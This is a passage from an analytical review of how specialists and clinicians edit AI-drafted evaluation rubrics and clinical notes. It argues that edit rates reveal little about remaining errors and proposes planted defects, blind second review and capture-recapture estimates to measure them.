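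Roughly a third of the 67 items flagged in review had faults that came from the original HealthBench rubrics. About 18 had faults from the model's draft, including foreign assumptions and extra requirements, and about five had translation errors. The model had detected some of the faults inherited from HealthBench. It flagged the antidepressant contradiction for human review, but the first specialist adopted the draft anyway, and a later reviewer corrected the contradiction.

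The model was better at noticing contradictions than at judging which requirements were redundant or too specific. Only the physicians caught those.

Later reviewers changed few criteria, but those changes had a large effect on grading. Hisada and colleagues had a grader apply the original and final versions of each criterion to identical answers. Its verdict changed on 28.3% of the criteria modified in the later reviews, compared with 10.7% of those that the model had only translated differently. Grading an unchanged criterion twice produced a different verdict 7.3% of the time.

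A second reader did not catch every fault at Google either. One edited rubric required engineers to add dependencies for a header file, a piece of shared code. Some valid-looking patches did not use that file, so they did not need the dependencies. The judge still rejected five patches for supposed compilation errors, although all five had compiled and passed the test for the bug.

### Point weights and severity labels

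These projects offer little evidence of whether machine-drafted weights anchor specialists. The CLR-voyance interface hid the points, so the fact that physicians changed none of them does not mean they agreed with them. After the physicians ranked the criteria by importance, an accuracy criterion came first in 96% of the obesity cases and 63% of the spine cases, but the scoring formula uses the points and ignores the order.

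Hiding the points may also have affected which criteria survived. Physicians kept only 27 of the 71 criteria that deduct points, although they considered 89% of all drafted criteria suitable. If the interface hid the minus sign as well as the number, a physician could have mistaken a description of a bad answer for something that earned points and reasonably rejected it. The finished rubric would then have lost a safety check.

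Physicians working on JHealthBench-L could see and change the points, and the final version has 14 changes among about 1,000 retained criteria. The published examples include corrections of obviously wrong signs, such as changing −8 to +8 for following the dispatcher's instructions. This is consistent with specialists correcting glaring errors and leaving moderate ones, as the cataract surgeons did with AI-drafted answers. But the weights originally came from physicians, so the specialists may have agreed with most of them.

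ScholarEval labeled each criterion "major" or "minor" instead of assigning points. The most common faults included wrong severity labels and criteria about a paper's results or presentation, which don't apply to a research idea. Moussa and colleagues report edits to 79.1% of the "review rubrics" and 13.4% of the descriptions of research ideas. They use "rubric" for a single criterion but don't say whether the percentage counts criteria or whole sets. If it counts sets, correcting one label would be enough to mark a set as edited.

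The experts in that project could consult the original peer reviews. They also had instructions to check that the model had extracted every relevant statement and to add any it had missed. Both conditions make omissions easier to find than when a specialist has only a question and a draft. But the published percentages combine additions with other edits, so they do not show how often the experts found an omission.

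### Light edits to a weak human draft

Specialists can also leave human-written drafts largely intact. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. In this ethnographic study, a researcher worked alongside the team, observed its meetings and interviewed its members.

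The developers drafted general evaluation criteria from online guides to good practice, then asked teaching experts to improve them. The developers knew their draft was weak. One expected it to score about six out of ten and thought expert input could raise it to nine.

The team held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts made the criteria more descriptive, clarified wording and adjusted rating scales, but did not substantially restructure the list. Talking to the chatbot afterwards prompted no major changes either.

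A light edit therefore did not mean that the draft was good, at least in its authors' opinion. The study also suggests that trust in machines does not fully explain light editing, because these experts were revising other people's work. It does not rule out anchoring to the developers' draft.

The interviews also suggest more ordinary reasons why the edits remained minor. Several experts confused judging the chatbot with judging the criteria. One needed "a minute to figure out what we were actually doing". Another wanted to see the criteria beforehand and have time to connect them to their own work. As a further reason, the researchers cite the experts' inability to change a criterion and immediately see how the automated judge's scores changed.

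These problems call for different remedies than bias does. A warning about anchoring would not help an expert who misunderstands the task, but a worked example or an extra day with the criteria might. The study followed one team and did not count the edits or compare the experts' criteria with an independently written list, so it cannot show how much each problem mattered.

### Two explanations for the shortage of additions

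None of these projects compared its machine-drafted rubrics with rubrics that specialists wrote from scratch. The low number of additions could therefore mean that the drafts were nearly complete, or that reading them narrowed the specialists' attention.

Edited rubrics can differ in completeness but have the same average number of additions. Suppose a task needs 20 criteria. One draft includes 19, and specialists add the missing one half the time. Another includes 14, and specialists add each of the six missing criteria one time in 12. Specialists add an average of half a criterion to each draft, but on average the first edited rubric covers 97.5% of the needed criteria and the second covers 72.5%.

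The source material for the drafts supports the first explanation. A model given the correct fix, the patient's later treatment or a physician's existing rubric can include much of what a specialist would otherwise have to recall. It also tends to include too much, so specialists would spend more effort cutting.

The differences between reviewers support the second explanation. One surgeon repeatedly added general points that a colleague never added, and later reviewers of the Japanese rubrics added criteria after the first specialists had finished. So at least one reviewer judged some of the drafts incomplete, and whether the gaps were filled depended on who reviewed them. Without a comparison group that wrote criteria from scratch, these differences do not show that the drafts caused the oversights.

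Google's project came closest to a test that could separate the explanations. Its engineers had already written rubrics from scratch for five bugs. If other engineers had edited machine drafts for the same bugs, Shi and colleagues could have checked whether the edited rubrics lacked requirements that the first group had thought of unaided.

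## Hospital edit logs and what a low edit rate can mean

Hospitals have far larger records of editing than rubric projects do. Software that drafts clinical notes can store both the draft and the version the clinician signs, so researchers can compare tens of thousands of pairs from routine work. These pairs give a dependable edit rate, but a low rate can mean either that the drafts were good or that clinicians overlooked their faults.

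### Fewer edits but more errors at NYU Langone

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a GPT-4 tool for summarising hospital stays, done before NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, introduced it. The test used 100 past admissions, each with one summary written by the patient's own clinicians and one by the tool. Ten residents (doctors still in training) read each patient's record for 10 minutes, then had three minutes to improve each summary without knowing where it came from. Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions, also without knowing the source.

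| | AI summary | Physicians' summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average length before editing | 282 words | 226 words |
| Share of the text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |

The senior physicians rated the edited AI summaries as more complete. But they found fewer invented or mistaken details in the edited physician-written summary in 52 of 200 comparisons, and fewer in the edited AI summary in 19. They saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the differences were slight, and the raters attributed many of the errors to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. GPT-4's input limit had forced the tool to summarize summaries, which newer models don't need to do.

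Small and colleagues take the lower share of edits as a sign that the AI summaries were closer to the hospital's quality standard. Their ratings support this for completeness but not for accuracy. The percentages also overstate the difference in editing, because the AI summaries were longer and the residents had the same three minutes for each. The total number of character changes did not differ significantly.

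The result doesn't show that the residents checked the AI summaries less carefully. The senior physicians rated only the edited versions, so nobody knows how many errors each summary had at the start. If the AI summaries started with more errors, residents who caught the same share in both kinds of summary would still have left more in the AI ones. Small and colleagues list automation bias as only one possible cause, and they suspect that the short time limit increased the number of errors left in the summaries.

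Small told Becker's Hospital Review (*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*) that AI text can convince clinicians that it is correct. The hospital has since linked every fact in a summary to the note it came from. A model that drafts evaluation criteria could similarly link each criterion to a guideline.

### Unedited notes at UC Davis

Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes in routine care. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the physicians' own error ratings for 356 drafts and edit rates from the software company's data on 960 notes. The ratings and edit rates don't cover the same notes.

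The physicians found no fault worth marking down in 68% of the drafts they rated. They found omissions in 18%, invented details in 11.5%, and remarks from the visit that the scribe had misreported or misattributed in 9.3%. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain.

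In the edit data, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) exactly as drafted. Taylor and colleagues did not link errors to edits, so we can't tell whether physicians left only sound notes unedited or did so regardless of content. In the first case, no serious error would have entered the record this way. In the second, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered it with a serious error and no edits.

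The amount of editing was a poor guide to how many faults physicians found. Otolaryngologists (ear, nose and throat specialists) gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they rated, but in the edit data they changed a median of 34.4% of the words. Family physicians found serious faults in some drafts and changed only 8.3%. The pilot had three otolaryngologists, and the edit data covered only 21 of their notes, so the difference could reflect the habits of one or two people. Even so, the difference is hard to explain if physicians edit mainly to correct errors.

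The survey may also have helped physicians notice omissions. One question was whether the draft left out anything they would have included if they had written the note without AI, which made them imagine writing it from scratch. The survey took a median of 38 seconds to complete. Rubric projects could use the same question for each draft, although rubric editors have no patient visit to recall when looking for omissions.

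### What clinicians change at UC Irvine

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Irvine compared AI drafts with signed notes on a larger scale. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* covers 62,811 pairs of note sections, in which clinicians dropped 216,199 drafted sentences, replaced 52,542 and inserted 165,939.

The insertions contrast with the very few criteria that specialists added to drafts for CLR-voyance and JHealthBench-L. Some of the gap arises because a heavily rewritten sentence counts as one dropped and one inserted. But clinicians had also just seen the patient and knew what the note should contain. Physicians in a second Irvine study said they added "pertinent negatives", such as symptoms the patient had denied, because they remembered asking about them.

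For that study, *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians about why they edit. Seventeen mentioned correcting errors to keep the record accurate. More mentioned other reasons: 26 wanted the note to read professionally and be quick to review, 25 wanted detail suited to their specialty, and 25 had billing or legal requirements in mind. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", in case the diagnosis later changed.

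Many of these edits alter clinical content. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), the same group sorted 713 edited passages from 200 notes. Tests and orders appeared in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3% and medicines in 27.3%, while changes of terminology or tone were much less common. One clinician corrected the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg.

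However, an edit to clinical content does not always correct a mistake. For example, replacing the brand name Lexapro with the generic name escitalopram edits the text about a medicine without changing its meaning. The researchers did not check whether the original drafts were right. They also had no category for shortening or rearranging text, although they found that clinicians often did both. Because they sampled only edited notes, their figures cannot be used to calculate an edit rate or a detection rate.

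Much of the editing seems to be shortening. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) counted everyday and technical medical terms in 71,173 pairs of note sections. Both kinds fell by more than a quarter between the draft and the signed note. Direct swaps, such as "hypertension" for "high blood pressure", accounted for only about 1.2% of the everyday terms that clinicians deleted.

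An average can also hide a few people who change nothing. Of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to classify, Cho and colleagues describe 175 as moderate editors and 28 as heavy ones. The other four left the count of medical terms unchanged in every section. They might have edited other words, trusted the scribe completely, or used it only for simple visits. In a rubric project with a dozen specialists, one specialist who changes nothing could approve hundreds of rubrics while the project's average edit rate stayed normal.

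### Drafts that clinicians did not use

Clinicians can also reject a draft by ignoring it. Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, examined the audit logs of 75 health professionals in New York who could start a reply to a patient from an AI draft or write their own. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the logs covered more than 55,000 messages, and the professionals started from 19.4% of the drafts the software showed them. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the hospital refined the model's instructions.

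Replies that began with a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for the others. The professionals chose when to use a draft, so they may have picked messages that were easier to answer. The system produced drafts for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply, so staff had more text to look through.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in hospital pilots used few drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. These records are good evidence that clinicians don't accept whatever a machine writes. But people who edit heavily can still leave errors in place, as some of the physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues did.

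Clinicians can ignore drafts, which also changes what an edit rate measures. If they discard the 80 worst drafts out of 100 and lightly edit the rest, the edit rate for the drafts they used will be low even though they found most of the drafts unusable. Specialists who must edit every draft rubric can't discard the bad ones, so hospital edit rates for voluntarily used drafts may make drafting look more reliable than it would be in a rubric project. An unused draft doesn't prove independent judgement either, because the audit logs record which button someone clicked, and that person may have read the draft first.

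Edit rates can also change for reasons that have little to do with the drafts. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* gives monthly revision rates for AI-drafted notes that nurses in Taiwan pass to the next shift. At one hospital, the share of drafts that night-shift nurses revised fell from 80% in October 2024 to about 60% in the next two months, while the day-shift share rose from 51% to about 62%. A change in the drafting system alone is unlikely to explain why the two rates moved in opposite directions. Nurses' workload, habits or patients may have changed, but the revision counts cannot show which.

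### How much a colleague's reply would need editing

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much work it would take clinicians to edit machine-drafted replies to patients' messages until they matched what the clinicians would have written themselves. The researchers, at Dartmouth College, compared models' drafts with replies that clinicians had written without them, using a second model to match the sentences. No clinician edited these drafts, so the figures are predictions rather than records of actual edits.

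The measure counts matching sentences (*M*), sentences the clinician would have to add (*A*) and sentences the clinician would have to delete (*D*):

estimated saving = 2*M* ÷ (2*M* + *A* + *D*)

The best models scored 25% to 26%. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 24%. A competent colleague's reply would therefore need about as much editing as the best models' drafts. Most of that editing would reflect preference, because the colleague's reply was presumably sound. For example, some clinicians said that telling patients what to do if they get worse is not worth the burden it places on them.

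This makes a high edit rate ambiguous too. A specialist who rewrites three-quarters of a rubric may have received a poor draft, or a good one that didn't match their own habits.

Seegmiller and colleagues describe their score as the expected reduction in editing, but the baseline is deleting the whole draft and writing a new reply. Suppose a clinician's own reply would have 10 sentences, and a 20-sentence draft contains four of them. Editing the draft means deleting 16 sentences and writing six, or 22 changes. Replacing it means deleting 20 and writing 10, or 30 changes, so the score is a 27% saving. But a clinician starting from an empty page only has to write 10 sentences, so the draft saves work only if deleting is much quicker than writing.

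The drafts also contained few questions for the patient. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medicines in 30%, while models with minimal instructions did so in 2% and 5%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI draft suggested a change of diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer could accept the dietary advice as reasonable and never think to ask about pregnancy.

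Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially once physicians edit less than 30% of the content. That could be a sensible goal for the people building the model, but it would be a risky target for reviewers, because the easiest way for them to reach it is to check less.

### How different drafts produce the same edit rate

A simple model shows how little an edit rate reveals. Suppose a share *p* of the drafted items is defective, and the reviewer finds and repairs a share *d* of those, which is the detection rate. If the reviewer leaves every sound item alone, then:

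edit rate = *p* × *d*

items still defective = *p* × (1 − *d*)

| | Good draft, careful reviewer | Poor draft, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Defective items in the draft (*p*) | 5% | 40% |
| Defects repaired (*d*) | 80% | 10% |
| Edit rate | 4% | 4% |
| Items still defective | 1% | 36% |

With 25 criteria per rubric, both reviewers make one edit per rubric on average. The careful reviewer leaves about one defect in every four rubrics, while the careless one leaves nine in each. If every edit is a repair, a 4% edit rate means that at least 4% of the items were defective before editing, but it puts no useful limit on how many still are.

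A falling edit rate is just as hard to interpret. Suppose 20% of items are defective and reviewers repair half of them, for an edit rate of 10%. The rate would fall to 5% if a better model halved the number of defects or if reviewers became half as likely to catch them. In the first case 5% of the items would remain defective, and in the second 15%. Taylor and colleagues propose monitoring the share of unedited notes for early signs that physicians are becoming less vigilant. A change could prompt an investigation, but the hospital would need other evidence to tell lower vigilance from better drafts.

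The detection rate depends on how often reviewers check a draft properly and how much they notice when they do. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed health professionals about using generative AI for clinical documents. The 56 regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of its output line by line, and those who trusted the output more checked less. If they caught 80% of the defects in the text they checked and none in the rest, their detection rate would be about 56%. The true rate could be lower, since people may overstate how carefully they check.

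### Edits that repair nothing

Real reviewers also edit items for style, billing or personal preference. Let *s* be the chance that they make such an edit to an item they have not repaired. The model becomes:

edit rate = *pd* + (1 − *pd*) × *s*

With *s* at 10%, both reviewers in the table have an edit rate of 13.6%. A reviewer who fixes no errors can reach the same rate by making stylistic edits to 13.6% of the items, so a log with many edits doesn't prove that anyone caught an error.

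In the Davis figures, about 32% of the rated drafts had a fault that physicians marked down, and physicians edited about 85% of the notes in the other sample. Even if the two samples were alike, and each note counted as one item, the edit rate would fit any detection rate from zero to 100%. If physicians repaired every faulty note, they must also have edited 78% of the remaining notes for other reasons, and if they repaired none, they must have edited 85% of all notes for other reasons. Both are plausible in a hospital where clinicians routinely shorten and restyle drafts.

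Measuring edit size does not solve the problem. Changing a penalty of −8 to a reward of +8 alters one character but can change which answer wins, while polishing a sentence may change 50 characters without affecting any score. A project could instead have someone classify each edit as a repair or a matter of preference, ideally by checking whether it changes the grade of any sample answer. The count of repairs would then give the product *pd*, but not *p* or *d* separately.

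The model leaves out items missing from the draft, because the edit rate's denominator includes only drafted items. A separate count of additions would be as ambiguous as the count of repairs.

### Planted defects

To find *p*, a project needs a separate estimate of *d*, which it can get by planting known defects in some drafts and counting how many the reviewers repair. Suppose they repair 25% of the planted defects and 4% of the ordinary items, and make no stylistic edits. Then *p* is 4% ÷ 25%, or 16%, and 12% of the ordinary items still have defects after review.

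The calculation should count only edits that fix defects. If reviewers edited 16% of the items but three-quarters of those edits were stylistic, dividing 16% by 25% would wrongly suggest that 64% of the items were defective. The project also has to exclude the planted items from the ordinary edit rate and remove any that remain before using the rubrics.

A small test gives a rough estimate. If reviewers repair 10 of 40 planted defects, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 14% to 40%. With an edit rate of 4%, between 6% and 24% of the items could still be defective. If reviewers repair 100 of 400 planted defects, the range for items still defective narrows to about 10% to 15%.

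The planted defects also have to be about as hard to notice as the model's own. In the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, extra time helped people catch predictions that the researchers had reversed but hardly helped with the model's natural mistakes. If reviewers catch 25% of planted defects but only 12.5% of natural ones, *p* is 32% rather than 16%, and 28% of the items are still defective after review. Researchers could reduce this risk by planting faults that earlier reviewers found in real drafts, but the estimate would probably still be too optimistic because somebody had noticed those faults.

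A project can also plant omissions by deleting sound criteria from a draft and counting how many the reviewers restore. If they restore 10% of the deleted criteria and add 0.2 other criteria per rubric on average, the drafts lacked about two criteria each and still lack about 1.8 after editing. But the drafting model generated the deleted criteria, and the ones it fails to generate may be less obvious to people too. Detection rates for wrong and missing criteria should stay separate, since reviewers could be much better at finding one than the other.

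### A second review without origin labels

A second group of reviewers can look for defects that remain after editing. They should see an unlabeled mix of criteria that the first specialist kept, changed or wrote. If they find more faults in the untouched machine-written criteria than in the human-written ones, the first specialist probably approved too many without changes. The test at NYU Langone had a similar design and found errors that the edit rate did not reveal.

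Second reviewers also miss faults, so the number they find is a minimum. Suppose they find genuine faults in 3% of the finished criteria and catch 25% of planted defects. The true figure is then about 12%. If the first review led to the same estimate, both would be more credible, although both could be too low if some defects are hard for everyone to see.

Reviewers may sometimes recognise the source even when the labels are hidden. Small and colleagues warn that their residents and senior physicians may have recognised the AI text from its style. The second reviewers may also overlook the same missing criteria as the first specialist.

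### Estimating what two specialists both missed

Finding those gaps takes specialists who have not seen the draft. For a random sample of tasks, a project could ask two of them to write criteria separately and from scratch. Their lists would show which requirements the edited rubrics lack. The overlap between the lists also gives an estimate of how many requirements neither person thought of:

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ overlap

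Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of criteria on the two lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch. Suppose one specialist lists 12 criteria, the other lists 10, and six appear on both. The second specialist found half of the first one's criteria. If that specialist also found half of all the criteria that matter, the total is twice the 10 on their list, or 20. The two lists contain 16 different criteria, so about four are missing from both.

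The method assumes that the two specialists find criteria independently, and a shared draft breaks this assumption. Suppose the task needs 20 criteria, and both specialists edit a draft that contains 10 of them. One adds two and the other adds none.

| | Written separately | Edited from the same draft |
|---|---|---|
| First specialist's criteria | 12 | 12 |
| Second specialist's criteria | 10 | 10 |
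| On both lists | 6 | 10 |
| Different criteria found | 16 | 12 |
| Estimated total | 20 | 12 |
| Estimated missing from both | 4 | 0 |
| Actually missing from both | 4 | 8 |

The shared draft makes the rubric look complete when it lacks eight criteria. The specialists agree on 10 because the draft supplied them, and that agreement lowers the formula's estimate of how many criteria are missing. Comparing only the specialists' additions doesn't help, because they have none in common, so the formula would divide by zero.

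The estimate can also be too low when specialists work separately, because some criteria are easier to think of than others. Suppose 10 of the 20 criteria are easy and 10 are hard, and each specialist finds 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each lists 11 on average, with about 8.5 in common, so the estimate is about 14 instead of 20. It is therefore best read as a minimum.

Superfluous criteria, by contrast, raise the estimate. If the first specialist in the original example had also listed four criteria that don't matter, the estimate would rise from 20 to about 27. The effect can be much larger. The two later reviewers of JHealthBench-L questioned 65 criteria between them but had only about one in common, so the formula would put the number of faulty criteria at roughly 1,000, nearly the whole set. Some of their objections were probably matters of taste. Before comparing lists,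 a project should therefore have other specialists remove the unnecessary criteria and decide which differently worded ones mean the same thing.

Another version needs only one specialist, who writes a list from scratch while the unedited draft serves as the other list. If the draft has 14 sound criteria, the specialist has 12 and nine match, the estimated total is about 19, and the two lists together contain 17. The model and the specialist may have learned from the same guidelines and textbooks, so they are likely to miss some of the same criteria, and the estimate will again tend to be low. It also gives only the number of missing criteria, so someone still has to identify them.
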